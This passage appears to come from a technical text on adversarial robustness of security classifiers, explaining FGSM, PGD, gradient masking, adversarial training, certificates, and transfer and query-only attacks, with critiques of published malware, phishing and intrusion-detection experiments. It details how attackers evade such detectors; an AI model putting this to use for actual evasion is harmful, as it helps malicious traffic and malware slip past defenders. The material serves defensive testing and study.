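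For example, one such step changes the output bias of the hand-set network. Each benign record contributes p to the loss's rate of change, and each malicious record contributes p − 1. The total is 0.358 − 0.214 = 0.144, so a step of size 1 lowers the bias from −2 to −2.14 and reduces the total loss from 0.605 to 0.589.

Unlike the SVM's objective, this loss is not convex in the weights, so training from different starting weights can produce different networks. That is one reason Zaro's networks varied so much between runs.

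### Strengths, and the trouble with tabular data

Hidden units can learn combinations of features that nobody specified. The hand-set network raises an alarm when both features are 4.5, but not when one is 4.5 and the other is 3 or less.

A network also stays the same size however much data it learns from. With 42 features, hidden layers of 64 and 32 units and one output, it has 4,865 weights and biases. K-NN would have to store about 7.4 million feature values for the 175,341 training records of UNSW-NB15, and search them for every new connection. The defender can update a network by continuing to train it from its current weights, but should mix the new records with old ones, because training only on new attacks can make the network worse at detecting earlier ones.

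Convolutional networks exploit the relationships between neighbouring pixels in an image, but the columns of a tabular feature vector have no such spatial order. For this reason, Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, used ordinary feed-forward networks to classify Android apps. They found no clear rule for how many units to use, and the share of malware in each training batch mattered more. For a network with two hidden layers of 200 units, raising that share from 10% to 50% reduced missed malware from 17.2% to 6.4% but increased false positives from 0.3% to 4.0%.

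Uneven feature scales and categories coded as numbers add to the difficulty. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarey (2026) trained a network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units for 20 passes through the data. It reached 85.7% accuracy on phishing pages and 77.4% on UNSW-NB15, while boosted trees reached 98.1% and 97.4%. They had numbered the protocols and services instead of one-hot encoding them, which may explain part of the gap on UNSW-NB15. Belavagi and colleagues reported 93.76% for a network on that dataset, so the 77.4% is probably due more to preparation and tuning than to the limits of neural networks.

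### Linear pieces and the input gradient

At any point, each ReLU unit is either on, with a positive sum, or off. As long as no unit switches, the score is an ordinary weighted sum of the features, so a ReLU network is linear within regions. The hand-set network has four, and the nearest evasion in each is easy to find:

| Units on | Score in the region | Point nearest to (6,6) with a score of zero or less | ℓ2 distance |
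|---|---|---|---|
| both | x₁ + x₂ − 8 | (4,4) | 2.83 |
| first only | x₁ − 5 | (5,3) | 3.16 |
| second only | x₂ − 5 | (3,5) | 3.16 |
| neither | −2 | (3,3) | 4.24 |

The robustness radius of (6,6) is therefore 2.83 in ℓ2, 4 in ℓ1 and 2 in ℓ∞. All three are smaller than for the linear SVM, but the weights were chosen for easy arithmetic, so the comparison is not evidence about networks in general. Lowering outbound volume alone, which was the smallest ℓ1 change that evaded the SVM, does not evade this network, because the second unit switches off once volume drops below 3 and the score stays at 1.

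Training uses the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. Carrying backpropagation one step further, to the features, gives the input gradient. The input gradient of the hand-set network's score is (1,1) at (6,6) and (1,0) at (6,2). It is zero at the benign record (2,1), where both units are off.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that this piecewise linearity makes networks easy to fool, because many changes that are each too small to notice add up to a large change in the score. If an attacker changes each of n features by ε in the worst direction, a linear score moves by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. With m = 0.5 and ε = 0.05, the score moves by only 0.05 with two features, but by about 3 with the 121 columns of NSL-KDD.

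The argument assumes that the altered record stays in roughly the same linear region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found the original and altered inputs in different regions. The score was also less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. Small changes can still add up, but the gradient at the original record may poorly predict the score farther away.

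### One step or many

The attack that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes one step:

x′ = x + ε sign(∇ₓL(x, y)),

where L is the loss and y the true class. For a malicious record, a higher loss means a lower score. FGSM therefore lowers every feature whose increase would raise the score and raises every feature whose increase would lower it, all by the same amount ε. With ε = 1, (6,6) becomes (5,5) and still scores 2. With ε = 2.5, it becomes (3.5, 3.5), scores −1 and evades the network.

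According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), a larger perturbation budget ε gives a higher success rate. This is usually true, but a single large step can overshoot the benign region. Suppose a network flags both very long and very short connections, using the score max(0, x − 5) + max(0, 3 − x) − 0.5, where a positive score means malicious. A record at x = 6 scores 0.5. A step of 1 takes it to 5, where it scores −0.5 and evades detection, but a step of 5 takes it to 1, where it scores 1.5 and is flagged. A larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does, so if a classifier seems to become more accurate as the budget grows, that is a sign of a faulty attack.

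Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes shorter steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

x(t+1) = Π[x(t) + α sign(∇ₓL(x(t), y))].

Here α is the step size, and Π brings the record back within the budget. For an ℓ∞ budget, Π moves any feature that has changed by more than ε back to that limit.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested whether PGD's result depends on where it starts. They ran it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different altered images, but their losses were close together. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but accepted that PGD might miss isolated points with a much higher loss. Their evidence comes from images, and feature vectors with categories and long-tailed counts may behave differently.

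### Why a test must attack the score

Multiplying the output weights and bias of the hand-set network by 10 multiplies every score by 10. No score changes sign, so the boundary and all the radii stay the same. The probability, however, becomes almost completely flat around (6,6). Its slope in each feature is p(1 − p) times the slope of the score:

| At (6,6) | Original network | Weights and bias × 10 |
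|---|---|---|
| Score | 4 | 40 |
| Slope of the score in each feature | 1 | 10 |
| p(1 − p) | 0.018 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Slope of the probability in each feature | 0.018 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| ℓ2 radius | 2.83 | 2.83 |

FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so in exact arithmetic even a tiny slope would be enough. But in 32-bit arithmetic, the probability rounds to exactly 1 once the score passes about 17. Software that computes the gradient from the rounded probability gets zero, so FGSM leaves the record unchanged. The tester then reports an attack success rate of zero, although the network is just as easy to evade as before. This is gradient masking, which also occurs with the RBF kernel at a large γ.

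Ordinary training can produce the same effect without anyone intending it. When every record is on the correct side, larger scores always reduce the cross-entropy a little further, because it never reaches zero. Multiplying the scores by 10 cuts the total loss on the six records from 0.605 to less than 0.00000001.

A test should therefore lower the score g directly. The gradient of g at (6,6) points in the same direction in both networks and does not include the factor p(1 − p).

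A network's score can also be flat in places. For example, the score max(0, x − 3) − max(0, x − 5) − 1 rises between x = 3 and x = 5 and then stays at 1. A record at x = 8 is 4 away from the boundary, but its gradient is zero, so an attack that follows the gradient cannot move from there. Starting from random points within the attacker's budget helps. With a budget of 4.5, about one start in six lands below 5, where the slope leads to the boundary, so 20 random starts succeed about 97% of the time.

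### Malware experiments

Grosse and colleagues ran an early test of gradient attacks on security data. They used Android apps from the DREBIN dataset, each described by 545,333 yes-or-no features. The attack calculated how much adding each absent feature would raise the predicted probability that the app was benign, added the feature with the largest effect, and recalculated. It could add at most 20 features, all from the app's manifest, and could not remove any.

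Against networks with two hidden layers of 200 units, the attack disguised between 63% and 78% of the malware they had detected, by adding 11 to 15 features on average. The success rate depended heavily on training settings, so testing one trained network gives only weak evidence of how robust a design is. For a network with two hidden layers of ten units, the rate was 56% when malware made up 40% of each training batch and 84% when it made up half.

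The attack chooses features by their effect on the probability and stops if no feature has a positive effect. When a probability rounds to 1, every effect is zero, so some attacks may have failed because of rounding rather than because the network was resistant. The same doubt applies to distillation, a defence in which a second network learns from the probabilities of the first. During training, distillation divides the scores by a number called the temperature. If the defender then sets the temperature back to 1, as is usual, all scores grow by that factor, as in the hand-set network. Distillation reduced attack success to 38.5% in the best case and made the network miss more malware, but a test on probabilities cannot show whether the boundary moved.

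Using fewer features made evasion easier. When Grosse and colleagues trained only on manifest features, the evasion success rate rose to as much as 99%, because each remaining feature had more influence. Demontis and colleagues limited the weights of a linear SVM to reduce the influence of individual features.

In *Malware Evasion Attack and Defense*, Huang, Verma and colleagues (2019) tested a network that classifies Windows programs by how often they call each of 491 system functions. Their white-box attack could only increase the counts. After it raised 12 features by 0.1 each, on a scale from 0 to 1, the network detected 9.9% of 28,874 malicious samples. Raising randomly chosen features did not reduce detection, so adding random noise to test records cannot replace testing with an attack.

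### Phishing pages and network traffic

In *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers*, the first of their two 2026 studies, Rajhans and Khawarey applied FGSM and PGD to a network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. The attacks had budgets of up to 0.3 standard deviations per feature. At the largest budget, accuracy on phishing pages fell from 91% to 30% under FGSM, but only to about 72% under PGD. The PGD result is suspicious because PGD should be the stronger attack.

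The second study tested this on UNSW-NB15 by varying the step size while keeping the number of steps at ten. Its measure, the Robustness Index, is the average accuracy over all budgets from 0 to 0.3.

| Attack | Farthest a feature can move | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, step 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| PGD, step 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| PGD, step 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| PGD, step 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.679 |
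| PGD, step 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.674 |
| FGSM | 0.30 | 0.713 |

Rajhans and Khawarey attribute PGD's weaker results to the clipping after each step. The middle column, calculated by multiplying the step size by ten, suggests a simpler cause. Ten steps of 0.01, the setting in the first study, cannot move a feature by more than 0.1, so PGD could not use most of the larger budgets. PGD overtakes FGSM once its steps are long enough to reach the limit. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 for a budget of 0.3, which leaves room for changes of direction. A defender should check that the number of steps times the step size exceeds the budget.

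Two things limit what these figures show about evasion. First, the attacks altered the whole test set, so the lost accuracy includes benign records that turned into false alarms, which an attacker trying to evade detection has no reason to cause. Second, according to the second study, its 48 phishing features have two or three possible values. Moving such a feature from one value to the next always takes at least one standard deviation, so a change of 0.3 produces a value that no real page could have. The experiment therefore measures how close the boundary is, but gives little evidence of whether a phishing page could cross it.

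*Evaluating Network Intrusion Detection Models for Enterprise Security* (Heydari and Nyarko, 2025) reports a third experiment, also on UNSW-NB15. It ran PGD for 150 steps and limited the change in each feature to a percentage of that feature's range. With a 1% limit, a neural network's accuracy fell from 79% to 50%, and a random forest's fell from 87% to 70%. At 5%, both were below 50%.

Extreme values distort such a budget, as they do scaling. If the largest transfer in the data is 10 million bytes, 1% of the range is 100,000 bytes, which is more than many entire connections transfer. The comparison with the forest is also doubtful, because a forest has no gradient. The altered records were therefore presumably built against the network, which would put it at a disadvantage. The list of encoded features includes the attack category, which reveals the correct answer. The network's fall to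 50% agrees with the other evidence that small changes matter, but the exact figures are unreliable.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues express adversarial training, or training on altered records with their correct labels, as

minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where the maximum is over all allowed δ.

Here θ stands for the network's weights and biases. The inner problem finds the allowed change δ to each record that maximizes the loss, and the outer problem adjusts θ to reduce the loss on the altered records. In practice, PGD approximates the solution to the inner problem at every training step.

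The hand-set network shows how this changes the boundary. Suppose every feature may change by up to 1. The worst change to each malicious record lowers both features by 1, so the record at (5,5) then scores 0 and the other two score 1. The benign records can rise by 1 in both features without switching on either unit, so they still score −2. The same calculation as before gives a rate of change of 0.358 − 1.038 = −0.680 for the output bias. A step of size 1 therefore raises the bias from −2 to −1.32.

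| | Output bias | ℓ2 radius of (6,6) | Total loss on unaltered records |
|---|---|---|---|
| before the step | −2 | 2.83 | 0.605 |
| after an ordinary step | −2.14 | 2.73 | 0.589 |
| after an adversarial step | −1.32 | 3.31 | 0.827 |

The ordinary step moves the boundary towards the malicious records, while the adversarial step moves it away from them. All six records are still classified correctly after either step, but the adversarial step leaves the benign ones closer to being flagged as malicious.

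Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on unaltered images and the loss on FGSM images. On handwritten digits, this reduced the error on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on images with random noise of the same size left the error at 86% to 90%.

FGSM proved too weak for training with large budgets. Mądry and colleagues found that a network could learn to recognise the narrow set of changes that FGSM produces and still have no resistance to PGD. With a budget of 0.3, their PGD-trained digit network classified 98.8% of unaltered images correctly, and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the figures were 87.3% and 45.8%. A network of the same design with ordinary training reached 95.2% on unaltered images.

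The network must also be large enough for adversarial training. Small networks that classified digits well after ordinary training gave every image the same label when trained with PGD. A malware detector that failed this way might label everything benign, so the defender should check detection and false positives before robustness. Training also takes longer, because seven PGD steps per batch require seven extra gradient calculations, or roughly eight times as much computation per training step.

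### Gains and costs on security data

In the 2026 experiments, Rajhans and Khawarey either replaced 20% of the training data with FGSM-altered versions or added such versions, at a budget of 0.05. Average accuracy under attack rose by 0.08 to 0.12, a useful but modest gain, while accuracy on unaltered records fell by 2% to 4%. The first study also reports a Robustness Index of 0.92 for an adversarially trained UNSW-NB15 network that was 73% accurate without an attack. An attack that works cannot raise average accuracy by 19 points, so this points to a fault in the test.

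Adversarial training helped Huang and colleagues' malware detector far more, raising its detection of altered samples from 30.4% to 93.1%. Detection of unaltered malware stayed at about 88%, and the share of benign programs classified correctly rose from 96.4% to 99.5%. However, the test used the same kind of attack as the training, and Huang and colleagues warn that the defence weakens against other methods. They also tried reducing the 491 features to 19 combinations. With this method, the detector caught 91.3% of altered samples, but its false-positive rate rose to almost 33%, which would make it useless on most computer networks.

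Small amounts of retraining can make a network easier to evade. Grosse and colleagues trained one of their networks for one more pass with 100 altered apps, and attack success fell from 73% to 67%. With 250 altered apps, it rose to 79%. They describe the ideal procedure as building new attacks against the retrained network and training again, but they did not do this. Without that repetition, the network learns to resist attacks on its old boundary, while the attacker can look for weaknesses in the new one.

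### Why protection depends on the changes used in training

Adversarial training optimizes a network only against the changes allowed in the min-max problem. A network trained against shifts of 0.05 standard deviations in every feature may not resist an attacker who changes three features by 2 standard deviations each. If training only adds features to malware, it doesn't cover attacks that remove them.

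The digit network of Mądry and colleagues lost accuracy sharply once the budget went slightly beyond the 0.3 used in training. It still kept good accuracy when they measured changes in ℓ2 instead of ℓ∞, so some protection can carry over to other distances, but a defender has to test for it.

Mądry and colleagues point out that a small loss under every allowed change would guarantee that no allowed attack succeeds. Adversarial training does not provide this guarantee, because PGD finds a harmful change without proving that it is the most harmful one. The loss must also be small on the records the network classifies in use, but training measures it only on the training records.

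### Certifying a small network

The simplest certificate, or proven lower bound on the radius, is the score divided by the network's steepest slope. For the hand-set network, that slope is √2 in ℓ2, so the radius of (6,6) is at least 4/√2 = 2.83, which is also the exact value. Multiplying the output weights and bias by 10 multiplies both the score and the slope by 10, so the certificate stays the same, whereas this rescaling can make the gradient attack on the probability give misleading results.

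Another method tracks the range of possible values through the layers. If each feature of (6,6) may change by up to ε, each hidden unit has a value of at least 3 − ε and the score is at least 4 − 2ε. The record therefore stays malicious for any ε below 2, so 2 is again the exact radius, this time in ℓ∞.

Such ranges are often too wide. The network with a flat score, max(0, x − 3) − max(0, x − 5) − 1, has a true radius of 4 at x = 8. The range calculation gives the first unit its lowest value, 5 − ε, and the second its highest, 3 + ε, although no single x produces both. The resulting lower bound on the score is 1 − 2ε, which certifies a radius of only 0.5. These errors can accumulate from layer to layer.

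An exact answer requires checking every possible combination of on and off units, as in the table of four regions above. Each combination gives a small optimisation problem like those for k-NN cells. A network with 64 and 32 hidden units has 2⁹⁶ combinations, about 8 × 10²⁸, so checking them all is impossible. For a small budget, however, the ranges show that many units cannot switch. If only ten could, 1,024 combinations would remain, which a computer can check quickly. Larger budgets and networks leave far more units that could switch.

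Rajhans and Khawarey note that certified defences still require a lot of computation. Randomised smoothing, one of the methods they cite, classifies many noisy copies of a record and takes a vote, so it doesn't need to check the network's units. Its guarantee holds only with high probability, and it applies to the vote, not to the original network.

For a small network, the defender can report both certificates and attack results. Suppose that, at some distance, certificates guarantee detection of 60% of malicious records, and another 25% are either missed already or disguised by PGD. The detection rate under the worst attack at that distance is then between 60% and 75%. A stronger attack or a tighter proof would narrow this range. PGD alone would give only the upper bound of 75%.

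## Testing all three under attack, with and without access to the model

A fair comparison of a support vector machine, k-nearest neighbours and a neural network keeps the records, the false-positive rate and the permitted changes the same, but uses the attack most likely to defeat each classifier. A single attack would not suit all three. PGD has no gradient to follow in a k-NN classifier, whose score is constant around almost every record, and plain gradient descent can lead away from the boundary of an RBF SVM. The defender should also run attacks that need no access to the model, because real attackers seldom have full access and because these attacks can show that a test with full access has gone wrong.

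### The test procedure

The defender first sets each classifier's threshold so that all three have the same false-positive rate on benign validation records, then keeps the thresholds fixed.

The defender then selects the malicious test records to attack. A classifier that already misses the records that are hard to detect can have a misleadingly low attack success rate, so the defender should compute success rates on the records that all three classifiers detect and separately report detection rates across all malicious records.

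The distance and the limits on each feature must also be the same for all three. An ℓ∞ budget favours attacks that change every feature a little, while an ℓ1 budget favours attacks that change a few features a lot, so choosing the distance after seeing the results could decide the winner. Each classifier then gets its own attack:

| Classifier | Attack with full access | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
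| linear SVM | divide the score by the size of the weights | exact radius |
| RBF SVM | gradient descent on the score, then a straight-line search towards benign records | upper limit on the radius |
| k-NN, k = 1 | one quadratic program per benign record | exact radius |
| k-NN, larger k | nearby-cell search and gradient descent on distances | upper limit |
| neural network | PGD on the score, from several random starts | upper limit |

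If some features can only increase, the division for the linear SVM no longer works, but the best attack is still easy to find because each feature changes the score at a constant rate.

For each malicious record, the defender keeps the smallest successful change that any attack found. Detection at a given budget is the share of malicious records that need a change larger than the budget. The defender plots detection against budget, raising the budget until detection reaches zero for every classifier. Detection must eventually reach zero if the attacker can change every feature freely, because a malicious record can then become an exact copy of one that the classifier classifies as benign.

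The table shows this for the four malicious records of the small dataset, (5,5), (6,5), (7,4) and (6,6). The first three classifiers are the ones from the previous sections, and their radii are exact. The last column is for an RBF SVM with γ = 0.1, trained on (2,1) and (5,5) and attacked by gradient descent that stops when its budget runs out.

| ℓ2 budget | Linear SVM | k-NN, k = 1 | Hand-set network | RBF SVM, gradient descent only |
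|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The RBF SVM's column differs from the linear SVM's in the first column, even though the two models have the same boundary. Gradient descent disguises (5,5) but moves the other three records away from the boundary, however large the budget. Judged by this column alone, the RBF SVM would seem the most secure of the four.

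On real data, the defender also needs enough records to measure the detection rate precisely. A detection rate of 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points when 100 records are attacked, and 1.6 points when 1,000 are. Each neural network design needs several training runs too, because the detection rates of two runs can differ by more than the standard error.

### Signs that an attack was too weak

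The last column of the table shows one common sign, attack success that levels off below 100% as the budget grows. Success that falls as the budget grows is worse.

Another sign is a black-box attack that beats a white-box one. A tester with full access can also run any black-box attack, so the white-box search must have missed some evasions. Likewise, FGSM should not beat PGD, though it did in Rajhans and Khawarey's phishing experiment, and random changes should not work as well as an attack of the same size. A classifier also should not be more accurate under attack than without one.

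Some checks require running the attack again. If more steps or new random starts raise the success rate considerably, the original search had not finished. If an attack on the score succeeds where an attack on the probability failed, the probability attack failed because of rounding or a flat probability curve.

A test can pass all these checks and still be too weak, because all its attacks may miss the same evasions. Ruling that out requires a lower bound on the radius.

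### Malicious PDFs

In 2013, Biggio and colleagues plotted how much malware linear SVMs, RBF SVMs and neural networks with one hidden layer missed as the attacker was allowed to make more changes. They used 500 malicious and 500 benign PDFs, with 500 files for training and 500 for testing in each of five random splits. They counted roughly 100 keywords in each file and capped each count at 100. The attacker could add up to 50 keywords but remove none.

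The false-positive rate was set at 0.5%, which allows about one false positive in each test set of roughly 250 benign files. One or two unusual PDFs could therefore shift the threshold, and averaging over five splits only partly corrects for that.

The attacker with full knowledge almost always evaded the linear SVM after 5 to 10 additions. Evading the RBF SVM took more additions. The networks seemed much more robust than either, but for most malicious files the attack on them stopped after a few steps because the gradient was close to zero. The attack used gradient descent on the output probability, which is nearly flat far from the boundary, and the hidden units used an S-shaped function that also flattens out.

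Biggio and colleagues therefore ran a second attack, which also imitates benign files. It minimises

g(x) − (λ/n) Σᵢ exp(−d(x, xᵢ)/h),

where the sum runs over n known benign files, h sets how far the pull of each one reaches, and λ sets how much imitation counts relative to the score.

The RBF SVM from the table shows how this helps. At (6,6), descending the score alone pushes the record by (0.16, 0.16), away from the boundary. Suppose the attacker knows the benign record (2,1) and uses the squared ℓ2 distance with h = 40 and λ = 5. The extra term pulls the record by (−0.36, −0.45), so the total is (−0.20, −0.29) and the record moves towards the boundary. The pull doesn't depend on the classifier's gradient, so a flat score doesn't weaken it.

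Imitation made the attack succeed far more often against the networks and do significantly better against an RBF SVM with γ = 1. The attack did worse with imitation against the linear SVM, because the gradient of a linear score already gives the most direct route and imitation moves the record away from it. A defender should run the attack both with and without imitation and keep the more successful result for each file.

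The networks therefore appeared to do better in the first test largely because of a weakness in the attack. Biggio and colleagues did not test k-NN, but they suggested that a search based on imitation could work against it.

They also simulated an attacker who knew the features and the type of classifier but not the trained model or its training data. This attacker submitted 100 files to the target, a fifth as many as the defender had, and trained a surrogate on the labels the target gave them. Without imitation, attacks developed against the surrogate evaded the real classifier only slightly less often than attacks with full knowledge did, so hiding the model gave little protection.

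Some of that success comes from favourable conditions, since the surrogate was of the same type as the target and was trained on files from the same collection. The queries mattered little. The target had classified almost all the files correctly, so surrogates trained on the true labels gave similar results, and a limit on queries would not have stopped this attacker.

### Why an attack on one model works on another

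In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow showed that altered inputs can also transfer between different types of classifier, including neural networks, SVMs and k-NN. This happens largely because two models that learn the same task from similar data often have boundaries that face in similar directions, so a change that lowers one model's score tends to lower the other's.

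If both scores are linear around the record, the effect is easy to calculate. Let θ be the angle between the two gradients. An attacker who follows the surrogate's gradient has to go a distance of

(target's ℓ2 radius) / cos θ

to evade the target. At 60 degrees this is twice the radius, and at 90 degrees the attack never succeeds.

Suppose the attacker uses the hand-set network as a surrogate for the linear SVM. At (6,6), the network's gradient is (1,1) and the SVM's is (0.24, 0.32), which gives cos θ = 0.99. The attacker must move the point a distance of 3.94 to evade the SVM, hardly more than the SVM's radius of 3.90.

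Whether an evasion transfers to the other models also depends on how far the attacker moves the sample. The smallest change that evades the network moves it to (4, 4), where the SVM still gives a score of 0.44 and raises an alarm. Continuing in the same direction until just past (3.21, 3.21) evades both the SVM and k-NN with k = 1. An attacker who works on a surrogate therefore does better to look for the lowest score within the budget than to stop at the surrogate's boundary. A defender who tests transfer with minimal changes will underestimate the risk.

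In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2019), Demontis and colleagues found that the success of a transferred attack depends mainly on how inherently vulnerable the target is and how complex the surrogate is. A complex surrogate's gradient varies more with its training data, so it is less useful for attacking another model. Against an unknown target, attacks built on a simple linear surrogate can succeed more often than those built on a large network.

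### Attacks that only send queries

An attacker can also attack the target directly by querying it. If the target reveals its scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient for each feature by raising the feature slightly, lowering it by the same amount and comparing the two scores. A full estimate on the 121 columns of NSL-KDD takes 242 queries. The ZOO (zeroth-order optimisation) attack saves queries by doing this only for randomly chosen features. SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) changes all the features at once, randomly raising some and lowering others. It needs only two queries per estimate, but each estimate is very noisy, so the attacker averages several.

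These methods can work despite fluctuations in the score that span less than the input change they test. They still fail where the score is flat over a larger area, as in k-NN, because both queries return the same score.

Decision-based attacks need only the classifier's label. They start from an input labelled benign and search for another benign-labelled input closer to the malicious record. Against the linear SVM, a tester might take the line segment from the benign record (2,1) to the malicious record (6,6) and repeatedly halve it, keeping the half that contains the boundary. The first midpoint, (4, 3.5), is labelled malicious. The next two, (3, 2.25) and (3.5, 2.875), are labelled benign. After three queries, the tester has an evasion 4.00 away from (6,6), compared with the true radius of 3.90.

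The Boundary attack starts from such a point, takes random steps along the boundary and keeps those that lead closer to the original record. HopSkipJump makes many small random changes to a point at the boundary and records which of them the classifier labels benign. It uses these labels to estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary, takes a step in that direction and halves the distance again.

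Neither method has a distance limit, so each should succeed on every record for which it has a starting point. The success rate is therefore a poor measure of robustness, and the useful result is the distance between the original and altered records.

### Nine classifiers on network traffic

*Adversarial Attacks Against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Sharma, 2024) tested nine classifiers on NSL-KDD, including a linear SVM, an RBF SVM, k-NN and a neural network, with white-box, transfer and query attacks. A journal version, also from 2024, gives more detail and some different figures. Most models used their software's default settings, which for k-NN means five neighbours. All features ranged from 0 to 1.

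Without an attack, the nine had similar F1 scores, between 0.74 and 0.81. The F1 score combines precision and detection rate in one number.

PGD needs a gradient, so the journal version applied it only to logistic regression, a linear model, and to a neural network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. On 1,000 test records, accuracy fell to 0% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.15 for logistic regression and 0.18 for the network.

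The network's small lead may not be real. Its accuracy hardly changed between budgets of 0.03 and 0.1, and the attack had to add random noise whenever a gradient vanished. Both suggest that flat regions hindered the attack, so 0.18 is an upper limit on the budget an attack needs.

The other attacks gave these success rates against the classifiers that concern the defender here:

| Target | Inputs built on logistic regression | Boundary and HopSkipJump |
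|---|---|---|
| neural network | 100% | over 86% |
| linear SVM | 100% | over 86% |
| RBF SVM | 100% (77% in the thesis) | 52.9% |
| k-NN | under 30% (thesis) | over 86% |

In the journal version, inputs built on logistic regression fooled both SVMs every time and did better than inputs built on the neural network against every target except a random forest. This agrees with the 2019 finding by Demontis and colleagues that attacks built on simple surrogate models transfer well. On UNSW-NB15, by contrast, the attack Flood and colleagues examined, which was built on a neural network, transferred well to other networks but poorly to decision trees.

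Several of the other results suggest that the attacks were weak. When the perturbation budget for inputs crafted against logistic regression rose from 0.3 to 0.4, their success rate against a decision tree fell from 81.8% to 46.9%. The larger changes presumably moved some records past the region the tree classifies as benign and into another it classifies as malicious. Keeping the best result from all budgets up to 0.4 would have given a success rate of at least 81.8%.

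ZOO failed against both the SVM and k-NN. The k-NN result was expected, but a linear SVM's score has the same slope everywhere, and the transferred inputs had fooled this SVM every time. The SVM failure must therefore come from how the attack was run. ZOO may have received labels or rounded probabilities instead of scores, and its limit of 50 iterations may have been too low.

The 52.9% for the RBF SVM is also doubtful, since the transferred inputs did better. A decision-based attack has no distance limit, so when it fails, it most likely never found a starting point. HopSkipJump began from random inputs, and random values in 121 columns are far from any real connection. An RBF SVM gives nearly everything far from its training data the same label. The attack could then succeed only on records with the other label, about half of a mixed sample, which is close to the reported 52.9%. If the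 random inputs were labelled "malicious", the successes would all be benign records turned into false alarms. This explanation is a guess, but a defender can check it by starting the attack from known benign records.

The study counted any change of label as a successful attack, including benign records that became false alarms, so its success rates don't measure how much malicious traffic would get through. The same problem affects *Securing data privacy in NIDS black box adversarial attacks*, which reports that a black-box attack cut accuracy on NSL-KDD and its predecessor to about 50%.

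The altered records were also rows of numbers, and nobody had to turn them back into traffic. elShehaby and Matrawy (2023) take the view stated in their title, *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*.

### Is k-NN resistant?

The journal version concludes that k-NN resists attack better than most of the other models and might suit uses where security is critical, but its results only partly support this. The Boundary and HopSkipJump attacks fooled k-NN more than 86% of the time, and Sharma reports 100% for the targeted versions, which try to make the model output a chosen label.

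With that target label, the attacks needed an ℓ∞ distance of more than 0.2 on k-NN, but stayed within 0.2 on all the other models except one, which also relies on stored examples. These distances are only upper limits on the radius, however. HopSkipJump estimates the direction of the boundary from small changes around one point, and k-NN's boundary changes direction wherever the set of nearest neighbours changes. The search may therefore have stopped at an evasion much farther away than the nearest one.

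The experiment did not include an attack designed for k-NN. The search of nearby cells or Sitawarin and Wagner's gradient method would have worked with five neighbours, and the exact method would have given the true radius with one neighbour.

The feature encoding may also explain part of the difference. Suppose a malicious record is identical to a stored malicious record, and the nearest benign record differs from it only in the service. The malicious and benign records then differ by 1 in each of two one-hot columns. With k = 1, the attacker has to move halfway in both columns to evade detection, which is a change of 0.5 in ℓ∞ and 1 in ℓ1. A shift of 0.18 in all 121 columns is much smaller in ℓ∞, but it can add up to 21.8 in ℓ1. If changes were measured in ℓ1, k-NN might be easier to evade than the network.

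The distance calculation helps explain why few transferred inputs fooled k-NN. A change δ moves a record closer to a benign record b, relative to a malicious record m, only through the dot product δ·(b − m). Columns where b and m have the same value contribute nothing to this product. The attack on logistic regression changes every column that has a weight, and many of those changes have no effect on which records are nearest. The low success rate is therefore evidence of how k-NN withstands an attacker who has only a linear surrogate, but it doesn't measure how close the k-NN boundary is.

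### Kernel machines and networks compared in 2026

*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger comparison of neural networks and kernel machines, though it does not include k-NN. Kernel machines score an input by its similarity to stored training examples. The RBF SVM is one kind. Kernel ridge regression and kernel logistic regression use the same form of score but minimise different losses, squared error and cross-entropy respectively.

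Most of the experiments used images. The table gives accuracy under PGD for two kinds of SVM and for LeNet, a small convolutional network, all with ordinary training. The Laplacian kernel is like the RBF kernel but uses the distance itself instead of its square. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, and KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters. The budget is the most the attack can change any pixel, on a scale of 255 steps.

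| Dataset | Budget | Laplacian SVM | RBF SVM | LeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0 | 90.0% | 89.6% | 90.5% |
| | 4 | 82.2% | 73.2% | 55.7% |
| | 8 | 69.1% | 50.7% | 26.9% |
| | 20 | 34.8% | 8.3% | 0.2% |
| KMNIST | 0 | 90.5% | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| | 4 | 87.3% | 88.7% | 92.4% |
| | 8 | 82.9% | 83.0% | 87.3% |
| | 20 | 60.4% | 49.5% | 57.6% |

On the clothing images, all three models are about equally accurate without an attack, but both SVMs are far more accurate than LeNet at every attack budget above zero. On the Japanese characters, LeNet is more accurate than the RBF SVM at every budget in the table, and the Laplacian SVM overtakes LeNet only at the largest budget.

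Adding a much larger network changes the ranking again. On KMNIST it kept 95.0% accuracy at a budget of 8, better than any model in the table, but only 30.7% at a budget of 20. On Fashion-MNIST its accuracy was already close to zero at a budget of 8. A comparison at a single budget could have ranked this network first or last, so the defender needs to see accuracy across the whole range of budgets.

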